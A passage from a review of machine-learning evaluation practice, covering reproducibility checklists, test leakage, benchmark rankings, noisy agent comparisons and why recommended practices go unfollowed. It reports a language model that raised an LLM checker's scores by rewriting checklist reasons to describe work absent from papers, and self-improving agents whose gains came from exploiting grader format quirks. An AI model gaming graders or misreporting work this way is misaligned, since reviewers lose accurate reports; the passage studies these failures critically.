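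Neither this form nor the 2024 NeurIPS checklist has a question about whether the baselines were strong or equally well tuned, or whether information from the test data leaked into training. An author could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about experiments even if the paper's method was compared with an untuned baseline and beat it on contaminated data. Checklists can reveal false statements only about the practices they cover, and these forms mostly cover what a paper reports.

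### Whether the answers match the papers

Very few people have compared checklist answers with the papers they describe. The NeurIPS 2019 organisers listed the accuracy of the answers as an open question, and it largely remains one.

Reviewers partly checked the answers about code. For about 40% of submissions, authors declared that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers. The remaining 28.5% isn't a rate of false answers, because reviewers could have missed a link or not looked for one, and some authors may have answered "yes" because they planned to release the code later. *Reproducibility in NLP* applied the 71.5% confirmation rate to its own forms, which lowered the share of papers with code from 46% to 33%. The lower figure is an extrapolation from another conference, made without checking the papers.

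It is plausible that authors commonly declare practices they didn't follow, but there is little direct evidence for it. The small check in *ReviewerGPT?* is one of the few to cover a range of questions, and it can't show how often authors wrongly claim to have reported error bars.

A larger check should now be possible because EMNLP requires authors who answer "yes" to cite the section of their paper that supports the answer. Jinnath and Zhao matched about 91% of these references to the section's text and released the results, but they haven't yet assessed whether the sections support the answers. Software could do some of the reading, as AuditOwl did when it compared papers with their code.

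The references don't always help readers check an answer. Authors typically cited each section a little more than twice, but in 132 of the main-track forms the average was above four. One author gave more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Anyone checking such a form would have to search most of the paper for each answer. Jinnath and Zhao also found that some authors who claimed to have discussed potential risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations.

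Any such check would need to allow for revisions, because authors complete the form when they submit and often change the paper before publication. A mismatch could mean that the original answer was wrong, or that the authors later cut the passage it referred to.

### An assistant for authors

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes a 2024 NeurIPS test of whether a language model could help authors check their answers to the paper checklist. Authors could upload their paper and completed checklist before the deadline. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the answer, the author's reason for it, the guidelines and the paper. It wrote comments and gave a score of 1 for no problems, 0.5 for minor ones or 0 for critical ones. Only the authors saw the results, so an honest answer could not hurt them with reviewers.

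The assistant received 234 submissions. NeurIPS (2024) reported that more than 70% of respondents to a follow-up survey found the assistant useful, and that a similar share intended to revise their paper or checklist. Only 78 people responded, and all of them had volunteered to use the assistant, so typical authors may have been less enthusiastic.

Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant twice. After the first round of advice, they changed at least one answer in 22 of the papers and rewrote at least one reason in 39. Most rewrote more than six of the 15 reasons, and more than half of the rewritten reasons at least doubled in length.

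Authors may have made these changes because they found mistakes in their first answers, which would mean the original forms weren't very reliable. But they may also have been finishing a draft before the deadline, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the assistant had caused the changes. Longer reasons aren't necessarily more accurate either. In the survey, 35 respondents described specific changes they planned to make, such as adding details about their experiments, which is better evidence of real improvement, although these were only plans.

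The assistant's judgements aren't reliable enough to show how many answers were wrong. Of the 52 people who described problems with it, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. Authors have a reason to dispute criticism of their papers, but the assistant also relied on GPT-4, which was much weaker than current models, and had trouble extracting text from some files.

The organisers also tested whether authors could get better scores without improving their papers. They had another language model rewrite only the reasons in the checklists, in response to the assistant's comments. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, partly because some of the new reasons described things that weren't in the paper and the assistant accepted them. NeurIPS concluded that such a system could be useful to authors but would be a poor substitute for human review. If reviewers relied on it, authors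 who cared only about acceptance could improve their checklists without changing their experiments.

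## Whether following the recommendations would change the results

Audits show that papers often skip recommended practices, but a paper with a flawed test can still reach the right conclusion. The argument that the gap matters has three premises:

1. Many papers skip a recommended practice.
2. Skipping it distorts the scores.
3. The distortion is about as large as the improvements that papers claim.

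If all three premises are true, many papers' conclusions are unreliable. The audits are good evidence that papers skip recommended practices. Testing the other two premises requires experiments in which researchers follow the practices and see what changes.

Tuning on the test data changes the scores, but some omissions, such as leaving out a confidence interval, don't. If the hospital team leaves out its interval, its classifiers still score 0.51 and 0.49, but readers can't see that luck could explain the difference.

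The danger also depends on what a paper claims. The hospital team might make any of four claims, and different faults threaten each one:

| Claim | The hospital team's version | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | The new classifier has an F1 of 0.51 | Any error in that score |
| Ranking | It beats the old classifier | An error that affects the two classifiers differently |
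| Reason for the gain | It wins because of its new design | Some other difference, such as more tuning |
| Performance in use | It would help the hospital find patients at risk | Test data unlike the hospital's future patients |

The absolute score is easier to spoil than the ranking. If each reported score is the true score plus some bias and some luck, then:

reported difference = true difference + (new bias − old bias) + (new luck − old luck)

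A leak that adds 0.05 to both classifiers' scores makes both scores wrong without changing the ranking, but the ranking could reverse if the leak adds 0.05 only to the new classifier's score.

### Absolute scores

After auditing 30 security papers, Arp and colleagues ran experiments to see how much some of the pitfalls matter. One experiment concerned programs that detect malicious Android apps. Researchers often take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. In a careless sample, most of the harmless apps will therefore come from Google Play and most of the malware from Chinese stores, so a program can score well by learning to tell the stores apart.

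To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They trained the same simple kind of classifier on each, using the app features from two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

| Features | Source of the malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
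|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| DREBIN | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

Recall fell by 12.2% with DREBIN's features and 16.9% with those of OPSEQS, while accuracy fell by only 1.4% and 2.5%. With DREBIN's features, the classifier would miss 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of 36. Accuracy changes little because ten of every eleven apps are harmless. A paper that made the mistakes of mixing the stores and reporting only accuracy would therefore hide most of the decline in detection.

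The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, which is good evidence that the program had learned to recognise the store. But malware that gets past Google's checks may also be harder to detect, which would explain part of the drop. The experiment also compares two extremes, so the score in a typical paper with malware from several stores would probably be less inflated.

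Evertz and colleagues tested leakage more directly by adding some of the test data to the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to a task. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the increase was almost proportional to the amount leaked.

One would expect this pattern if the models memorised the leaked examples. A model that normally gets 55% of examples right and memorises a fifth of the test set would gain 0.2 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.09 in accuracy, and doubling the leak would double the gain. The relationship is slightly different for F1. The experiment is less informative about leaks in a model's original training data, where the test questions may be a tiny part of an enormous collection and outsiders usually don't know how many were included.

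Absolute scores can also be misleading even when researchers have done nothing wrong. The best evidence comes from ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *train test split* (2025) describes the usual guidance as running a model on the test set only once, but thousands of researchers tested repeatedly on the same pictures.

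To test whether CIFAR-10 scores hold up on new data, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set that matched the original as closely as possible. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models. The team then repeated the exercise for ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) reports drops of 11% to 14% on ImageNet and 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

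"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that models were less accurate on new test pictures because the pictures were slightly harder and the models couldn't cope with even this small change, not because researchers had tested repeatedly on the old pictures. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have gained less accuracy on the new pictures than on the old ones, but they gained more.

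An absolute score can be off by more than ten points even when the new data come from nearly the same process. By comparison, neighbouring models in the image-classification ranking that Bajgar and colleagues studied were typically only 0.86 points apart. Distortions in absolute scores are therefore easily as large as the claimed gains, but following the recommendations would remove only some of those distortions.

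### Rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and agrees that models' accuracy doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, but their ranking does to a surprising degree.

The replications support this. On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, the models ranked in almost exactly the same order as on the original ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further in *ImageNot*, building a dataset the size of ImageNet but as different from it as possible in other ways. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking as on ImageNet. Each model's improvement over earlier ones was also strongly correlated between the two datasets.

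Kaggle contests provide a broader check. Participants test their programs many times on one set of held-out data, and the organisers use a separate set to decide the winners. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over a hundred of these contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the reused data.

Even the malware experiment fits Hardt's argument. DREBIN's features beat those of OPSEQS on every measure in the table, whichever store the malware came from, so a paper claiming only that DREBIN's features were better would have been right on both datasets.

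But these studies mostly test one departure from the textbook, the heavy reuse of a shared test set. Everyone who competes on ImageNet uses the same pictures, so any bias from reuse probably affects all the models similarly. Many of the faults auditors find instead favor one method over another. For example, a team that tunes its own method carefully but leaves the baseline at its defaults understates only the baseline's performance. McGreivy and Hakim reversed seven of ten published speed comparisons by using stronger baselines, and the leaks that Kapoor and Narayanan found in the civil-war papers helped complex models much more than simple ones.

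The models in these replications also differed a lot in quality. Salaudeen and Hardt chose famous designs that many other researchers had already used and found to work. Models from a random sample of papers claiming to beat those designs might do much worse.

Large differences are simply easier to reproduce. If two scores vary independently from run to run with a standard deviation of s, and follow a bell curve, the chance that one run of each method puts the better one first is:

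Φ(true difference / (s × √2))

The spread that Bajgar and colleagues measured for one image classifier implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 points. With that much variation, comparing a single run of each model would almost always identify the better one if they differed by 5 points on average, but only 80% of the time if they differed by 0.86 points. A ranking of models from a decade of progress can therefore be stable even if many of the individual improvements are doubtful.

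*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows that, on several popular sets of benchmarks, the choice of tasks can also significantly change how methods compare. This is consistent with the *ImageNot* result, because *ImageNot* changed the images but kept the basic task of classifying them.

Hardt doesn't extend the optimistic argument to today's language models either. Researchers usually don't control these models' training data, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more material like the test. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

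Another problem is that benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking, which can change when weak models are added. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by how many rivals they beat, added up over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of the tasks, so it leads two wins to one. Now add two weak models that beat A on the third task but lose every other comparison with A and B. A now has six wins and B has seven, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this. Hardt says that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

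### Close comparisons between self-improving agents

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured how reliable rankings are for methods that try to improve an AI agent without retraining its language model, a busy area of current research. In these methods, a program rewrites the agent's instructions, notes or tools, tests each new version, and keeps the ones that score higher.

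Chance enters such a comparison in two places. Testing the same version twice gives different scores, and running the whole method twice produces different final versions. If σ² is the variance from testing and τ² is the variance from running the method, the variance of a single reported score is:

σ² + τ²

Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods repeatedly on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million test attempts. The typical standard deviation of a single score ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points across the benchmarks.

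They then collected 171 results from nine papers in the area. The new method's median lead over the strongest competing method was 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run.

By a calculation like Krishnamachari's rule of thumb, researchers would need about 5 runs per method on the least noisy of the four benchmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point lead. They would need about 23 on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. In a simulation with one run per method, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench and 51% to 73% of the time on the other three benchmarks. Random guessing would pick the best method 25% of the time.

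The third premise holds here because chance alone can produce differences as large as the claimed gains. This doesn't mean that most published winners are worse than their rivals. If a method really is 3.4 points better, one run of each method on Terminal-Bench would still favour it about 72% of the time. A win in a single run is therefore some evidence that a method is better, but much weaker evidence than readers would expect from a results table.

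Noisy tests can also make the methods themselves worse, because they use test scores to decide which changes to keep. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate sets of instructions and found that some helped. Choosing the best candidate for each task would have raised the success rate by about 3.4 points more than luck could explain. But the usual selection rules picked the better of two candidates only 49% to 50% of the time. Repeating the tests could therefore lead to better agents as well as more accurate papers.

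### The dispute over error bars

Ben Recht, a coauthor of the ImageNet replication, thinks the demand for error bars is a mistake. In *metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025), he endorses a commenter's view that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors and that mandatory significance tests would stifle progress. Sampling error comes from which examples happen to end up in the test. A systematic error pushes the score in one direction no matter how many examples there are, as the mix of app stores did in the malware experiment.

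Recht also argues that the field did extremely well even though researchers ignored the warning in classical statistics against reusing test sets. Recht concludes that worries about running many comparisons without correction are "wildly overstated", and wants conferences to require open code, data and models rather than more statistics, so that readers can try a method and decide for themselves.

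The post was partly a reply to Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*. Hullman is also wary of significance tests, but asks what else would make authors match their claims to their evidence. A comment under Hullman's post points out that authors say their new method is better and should replace the old one, and rarely say just that it scored higher in a few settings. Oh (2026) similarly argues, in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, that calling a model the state of the art suggests it is meaningfully better than the alternatives, which a higher average score isn't enough to show.

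In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) agrees with Recht that rules shouldn't restrict researchers' freedom and calls the NeurIPS checklist "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape". But he argues that a bad checklist doesn't show that statistics itself is arbitrary, and that statistics has much more to offer than error bars.

Recht's history is good evidence that a field can progress without error bars. It is weaker evidence that error bars wouldn't have helped, because nobody has seen the same field develop with them. The successes Recht has in mind were also mostly large and easy to reproduce, but readers need an estimate of the variation to judge a lead of about 3 points between noisy agents.

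Open code would help a great deal, but slowly. All four of the flawed civil-war papers shared their code and data, yet the errors persisted for years. A reader who runs a downloaded method once also gets only one noisy score, which can reveal a difference only if it is large.

### The reason for a gain

Recht's point about systematic error is much stronger when the gains are large. Some papers on self-improving agents report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are too large to be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. They searched the rewritten instructions for the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, then added only that rule to the original agent.

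Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It usually worked because of a quirk of the test, such as a grader that accepted answers in only one format. In other cases, a team had released its method with a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one.

Zeng and colleagues then repaired the tests by restoring the official version or grading answers on their meaning. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8, and rerunning several of the methods on repaired tests didn't bring the gain back.

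The agents did score higher on the original tests, and a confidence interval would have confirmed these gains. But most of the gain came from one formatting rule, so it was a mistake to credit a general ability to improve. Zeng and colleagues deliberately chose the largest gains, so smaller ones may be more genuine. On several benchmarks, the original agent also scored so high on the repaired test that there was little room to improve.

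Earlier research on finding security flaws in software had a similar problem. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for vulnerable code. Arp and colleagues examined 39,757 code snippets from the dataset its developers published with it, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Certain sizes of buffer, a block of memory set aside for data, seemed to appear only in vulnerable snippets or only in safe ones, and the network was using accidental clues like these.

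A simple linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker on the same data. Without that baseline, a reader could easily have credited VulDeePecker's score to its more elaborate neural network design. The linear classifier may have relied on the same clues, so the result doesn't show that it is better at finding vulnerabilities.

The stable rankings in the replications show that one trained model beats another, but they don't show that its new component is the reason. A lead that comes only from better tuning also persists on fresh data.

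A wrong explanation can also spread to later papers. Schaeffer (2026) describes a paper, chosen for a talk at the 2025 ICLR conference, that claimed a new sampling method was better than all the alternatives. (A sampling method is a rule for choosing each next word from a language model's predictions.) A researcher who looked into the claim found that without controlling for tuning, almost any sampling method could look like the best. According to Schaeffer, a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2025 relied on the method's supposed superiority to draw a faulty conclusion about the limits of language models. Schaeffer helped write the critique, so this is one side's account.

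### Performance in use

People who deploy a model need to know how well it will work on their own data. A stable ranking can help them choose between two models, but they can't tell from it whether the better one is good enough. In the malware experiment, DREBIN's features were the better choice on both datasets. But a company that expected to miss 4% of malicious apps and instead missed 15% might have wanted extra protection.

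How researchers prepare test data can make a score even less relevant to real use. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens (the short pieces into which a language model divides text) and 29% were longer than 1,024. Many models in this research had length limits of about that size, so the flawed code may have been cut from the input. If such a model still labels the function correctly, it may be relying on something other than the flaw.

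A model's name doesn't always identify which version the researchers tested, either. In another of their experiments, different releases and compressed copies of a model differed in precision, recall and how well they resisted attempts to bypass their safety rules. A user who downloads a model of the same name may therefore get noticeably different results.

Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, doubts that any leaderboard can measure the value of generative AI in use, and expects customers to decide it by what they pay for. That seems reasonable for a coding assistant that people use in thousands of different ways, but less convincing for a malware detector or a program that predicts hospital readmissions. Customers can't easily notice the malicious apps or the patients that such a program misses. A test on data from the right app store, or from the hospital's most recent patients, could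 give them a fair estimate of the program's performance before anyone relies on it.

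## Why known recommendations go unfollowed

Advice on how to test methods is older than most of the papers that don't follow it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 1988 article complaining that AI researchers rarely published any evaluation of their programs' performance. They also cite a 2009 study of search-engine research, which found that researchers kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, so a long series of reported improvements produced very little overall progress.

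There are five common explanations for why this continues, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Authors don't know the practice | Faults become rarer as guidance spreads |
| It costs too much computing or time | Authors follow cheap practices and skip expensive ones |
| The standard is unclear or disputed | Authors follow definite rules, and their errors on vague ones go in both directions |
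| Authors copy earlier papers | Habits differ between subfields and outlast the reasons for them |
| Publication rewards a high score | Faults tend to favour the authors' own method |

More than one reason can apply at once. For example, a newcomer might not know a practice because it was absent from the papers they copied.

### Authors may not know the practice

Many authors are new to the field. ICLR handled 2,978 submissions in 2021 and 18,790 in 2026, according to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026). If every team from 2021 had submitted the same number of papers in 2026, they would have written only 16% of that year's submissions. Established researchers may submit more than they used to, but many of the 2026 authors probably learned to run experiments recently.

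Some recommended practices also require specialist knowledge. McGreivy and Hakim think weak baselines in fluid research arise partly because machine-learning researchers know too little about conventional solvers. Even experienced solver developers can find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation, and specialists publish few benchmarks for outsiders to consult. But lack of expertise can't explain most of the unfair comparisons, because more articles broke the rule about equal accuracy than the rule about efficient solvers, and researchers need no special training to see that a rough answer is quicker to calculate than a precise one.

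If ignorance were the main problem, faults should become less common as guidance spreads. Something like this has happened in research on graphs. Ritzert found that the share of papers reporting standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, but then stopped rising.

Elsewhere the trend looks flat or downward. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) audited 121 papers from the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) and found confidence intervals in 32% of them. Janez Demšar's earlier review of ICML papers from 1999 to 2003 found intervals or something similar in 19% to 48%, depending on the year. Demšar also recommended ways to compare methods, so researchers publishing in 2017 had guidance available.

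Formal statistical comparisons seem to have become rarer. Demšar found statistical comparisons in up to 53% of papers, including some that used informal methods, while Király and colleagues found formal ones in only 3%. Counting only t-tests, Demšar's range was 4% to 16%. Significance testing also declined in machine translation after 2011, long after researchers had learned about it.

These declines don't rule out ignorance as a cause, because newcomers may be joining the field faster than they learn its methods. None of the 39 papers with confidence intervals in the 2017 sample explained the calculation or cited a source for it. Király and colleagues suspect that many authors don't know how to do the calculation properly and rely on bits of code that researchers pass around. That is plausible, although authors who use a standard formula may see no need to explain it.

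Errors in general don't seem to be becoming less common either. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which introduced the GPT-5 checker, reports that the checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Many of these mistakes were mathematical, so this is only indirect evidence about testing.

People who know the advice break it too. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) write that every pitfall they describe has come up in their own work. Biderman withdrew some submitted papers after learning of problems in them, which is consistent with ignorance. Scheirer regrets not always having scrutinised data sources or evaluated models rigorously enough, which sounds more like not getting round to it. They complain that earlier recommendations have gone unheeded, and blame a research culture that doesn't enforce its own norms.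 Most of the security authors whom Arp and colleagues surveyed called unsuitable metrics easy to avoid, though nearly all had just read an audit on the subject.

### The practice may cost too much

Ten training runs cost about ten times as much as one, and human raters usually have to be paid. Sometimes it may be sensible to skip a recommended step because of its cost. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the breakthrough paper on ImageNet, which combined several techniques without testing what each contributed. Several later turned out to be unnecessary. But the result was so good, and the experiments so expensive at the time, that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it.

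Researchers often skip even the recommended practices that take little work, which suggests that effort isn't the main reason recommendations go unfollowed. Only 11 of the 121 NIPS papers (9%) compared the new method with an uninformed baseline, such as a program that always gives the most common answer, although this takes almost no computing. A comparison with a state-of-the-art method takes far more work, yet 66 papers (55%) included one.

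Researchers also skip other practices that take little effort. Most of the text-generation papers that Gehrmann and colleagues checked included human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Only a quarter of those papers tested the ratings for significance, which takes a computer a few seconds. Most of the security papers that Evertz and colleagues audited left out the language model's exact version, which takes a few words to state. In fluid research, a fair comparison would often have needed less computation than the unfair one, because it would have used a coarser grid.

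Authors may skip some steps that take little effort because they consider them pointless. If a dataset has ten equally common categories, readers already know that random guessing is right 10% of the time. The 9% figure therefore probably overstates how many papers left out something useful, but the effort required still doesn't easily explain the omissions.

Researchers' own reports of what limits them are also evidence against computing as the main obstacle, at least in text generation. Zhou, Daumé III and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, asked 61 people who research or build programs that generate text which resources limited their evaluations most. Suitable datasets were among the top three for 59% of respondents, expert annotators for 50% and the cost of crowdworkers for 37%. Computing and engineering were among the resources least often ranked in the top three.

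Money affected how respondents used human ratings. Of those who used crowdworkers, 47% said they always or often used them only for models that had already scored well on automatic metrics. This saves money, but if a metric underrates a model that people would prefer, they may never get to rate it.

The survey is from 2022, and computing is probably a bigger obstacle for people who test today's AI agents. A fair comparison on Terminal-Bench could take 23 full runs of each method, according to Zeng and colleagues' figures. A small team can reasonably skip that many runs, but still has little reason to leave out an interval based on the test questions, which requires no further runs.

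The argument that recommendations go unfollowed because they take too many resources is stronger if the scarce resource is the authors' time. Lipton and Steinhardt say that many of their own recommendations would take only a few extra days of experiments and some more careful writing, but a few days is a lot in the week before a conference deadline. A team might also skip twenty one-hour steps because together they take too long. Audits can't test this explanation because they don't record how much time the authors had left.

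### The standard may be unclear or disputed

"Use a strong baseline" is hard advice to follow if experts disagree about which baselines are strong. Király and colleagues found some evidence of such disagreement when they compared their own ratings.

The study screened the abstracts of all 679 papers from NIPS 2017 and kept those that proposed a new method for predicting outcomes from tabular data. One of the three raters had more than 15 years of experience, and the other two were more junior. Two of them read each paper separately, and the third settled any disagreements. They recorded whether each paper used real and artificial data, which baselines it included, and whether it reported intervals or a formal comparison. They didn't judge whether the statistics were correct.

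They measured agreement with kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Item | Senior and first junior | Senior and second junior | Two juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| State-of-the-art baseline | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Reasonable alternative, if no state-of-the-art baseline | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

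The raters generally agreed on whether a paper gave intervals, but the senior rater often disagreed with both juniors about baselines. On two other papers, the three reached no majority view, solely because they disagreed about baselines. For one of these, the senior rater saw neither a state-of-the-art baseline nor a reasonable alternative, one junior saw a reasonable alternative, and the other saw a state-of-the-art baseline.

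Király and colleagues conclude that the field agrees baselines should be representative but has only a vague idea of what that means. If three people who have discussed the criteria can't agree on this, authors and reviewers probably can't either.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the form asked about a "justified" gold-standard baseline. Some raters gave credit for a widely accepted baseline even if the paper didn't explain the choice, and others were stricter, so they may have disagreed more about how to read the form than about which methods were best. One pair also agreed poorly on the fairly simple question of uninformed baselines (kappa 0.14), although kappa, like alpha, can be low when few papers follow a practice.

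It is also difficult to justify a metric without first deciding what it should measure. One person Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that linguists consider fluency and grammaticality clearly distinct, but that most language-processing researchers don't know the difference. When asked what qualities their program should have, others named a metric.

Some researchers also disagree with the advice. In the survey, 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, whereas methodologists usually want authors to choose a few and justify them. An author who reports ten metrics for this reason is following what they consider good practice, as is one who omits significance tests because they share Recht's doubts about them.

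But authors also ignore clear rules, such as the rule to state a model's version. Far fewer of the NIPS papers compared their method with guessing than with the state of the art, although a comparison with guessing is easier to define. Vague rules also don't explain why so many mistakes favor the new method. If authors were just confused about how much tuning is fair, some should tune the baseline more than their own method.

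Vague recommendations may do harm mainly by making other problems harder to stop. McGreivy and Hakim point out that researchers choose which equations, settings and metrics to report, and tend to choose those that give good results if they decide after seeing the scores. Many questionable research practices work this way. When several baselines are defensible, a reviewer can't easily object to the one that makes the new method look best.

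### Authors may copy earlier papers

The easiest way to design an experiment is to repeat the one in the last good paper on the topic. This also makes the new scores comparable with the old ones and gives reviewers what they expect. But researchers who do this inherit any faults in the earlier design.

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that researchers work this way. They interviewed 18 people from 12 organisations and based their survey on the themes of those interviews. Asked what guided their choices in evaluation, 55% of survey respondents put existing standards and practices in their top three (67% of academics and 43% of other respondents). Fewer chose the availability of datasets and metrics (36%) or maintaining performance in real use (29%).

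Respondents' intended audience was mostly other researchers. Reporting results in a paper was a goal for 77% of them, and for 90% of academics. Most (57%) always or often used metrics developed for a different task. One interviewee said that reviewers cared only about how many benchmarks the team had run.

Zhou and colleagues recruited a small group through their own contacts and social media, and didn't compare the respondents' stated reasons with the papers those respondents had written. "Existing standards" could also include good ones, so the 55% aren't necessarily copying bad practices. The survey is better evidence that precedent matters to researchers than that it causes the faults auditors find.

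If it does cause faults, they should persist after their original justification has gone. Ritzert found a good example in the group of old graph datasets that includes Cornell. These datasets are small and test graph learning poorly, and some leak test data. Researchers published replacements in 2023, but the old datasets appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 conference papers that used any of the five dataset groups Ritzert tracked, and their use has been growing. Researchers do sometimes move on, since another old collection has become less popular over the same period.

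If researchers copy each other's evaluation practices, papers on the same dataset should also share habits. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers on one reading-comprehension dataset and found no significance test or confidence interval in any of them. Most of those papers gave only the best model's score, without saying how many models were trained. The missing tests and intervals are weak evidence of copying, because only 11% of papers at ICLR 2017 mentioned either one. At that rate, ten papers with no shared habits would all lack them about 31% of the time.

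The differences between research areas are larger. About 80% of recent graph-learning papers report standard deviations, whereas Zeng and colleagues found no variance estimates in nine papers on self-improving agents. Researchers in both areas want to publish at the same conferences, so publication incentives alone can't easily explain the gap. Different customs could explain it, but so could cost, since training a small graph network many times is much cheaper than running an agent repeatedly.

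Copying can even push out a recommended practice directly, since translation researchers who copy scores can't run the usual significance test.

Copying can't explain where a habit comes from, or why some habits spread and others die out. In 2011, a newcomer to machine translation research who copied recent papers would probably have included a significance test. Researchers later dropped the test but kept BLEU. If they had only copied earlier papers, good habits should have lasted as long as bad ones.

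### Publication may reward a high score

Weak tests might spread partly because they help authors publish. An author who tunes a baseline carefully may find that the new method no longer beats it, and then be unable to publish the paper. If reviewers seldom notice poorly tuned baselines, careful authors will publish less than careless ones, even if nobody intends to mislead.

Lipton and Steinhardt wrote an influential account of how this gap might have come about. The field has grown rapidly since deep learning became successful around 2012. Each reviewer now has more submissions and less time for each one, and a smaller share of reviewers are experienced. Newer reviewers may be more likely to demand a novel design or to be impressed by an irrelevant theorem. Early in Lipton's doctorate, a senior colleague advised adding more equations to a paper, as a realistic view of how reviewing works.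 A reviewer may also let a flawed paper through because rejecting it doesn't guarantee that the authors will fix the flaw before submitting it elsewhere.

Lipton and Steinhardt also think complacency plays a part, since strong results can seem to excuse weak arguments. Reporters like dramatic claims, and investors have sometimes funded a company on the basis of a single paper. Lipton and Steinhardt call all of this speculation. They take most of their examples of bad practice from their own papers and those of researchers they admire.

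Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the idea that lower standards might speed up research. Some readers of their draft compared the field to a training algorithm that takes quick, noisy steps and reaches a good solution sooner than one that calculates each step exactly. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that many of the papers behind deep learning's success reported careful experiments, so the field may have succeeded despite its bad habits.

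The evidence that growth made reviewing worse is mixed. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that ICLR reviewers agreed less with one another as submissions increased. NeurIPS ran a better test in 2014 and again in 2021, each time having two separate committees review the same sample of submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that repeating the process would change about half of the list of accepted papers.

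The two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of submissions and they disagree on 23%, about 11.5% of all submissions are accepted by the first committee but rejected by the second, which is nearly half of what the first committee accepted. The result was about the same in 2014, so reviewing was already very noisy before most of the growth.

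Reviews may have become shallower since then. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), a language model rated how much genuine analysis ICLR reviews contained, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.03 in 2021 to 2.80 in 2025, and the share of reviews that looked more like quick intuition than analysis rose from 11% to 35%. These figures depend on one model's judgement, and the cause could be the conference's growth, reviewers using chatbots or something else.

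None of this shows that reviewers punish rigour, and the little evidence on acceptance suggests the opposite. *Reproducibility in NLP* found that papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, as were papers that reviewers rated as more reproducible. But "yes" answers went with a reproducibility rating only 0.04 points above average, so reviewers barely distinguished between authors who declared a practice and those who didn't. The checklists also had no question about the strength of the baselines. Describing every setting in detail doesn't put a paper's main result at risk, but adding a stronger baseline might overturn it.

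### Whether faults favour the authors' method

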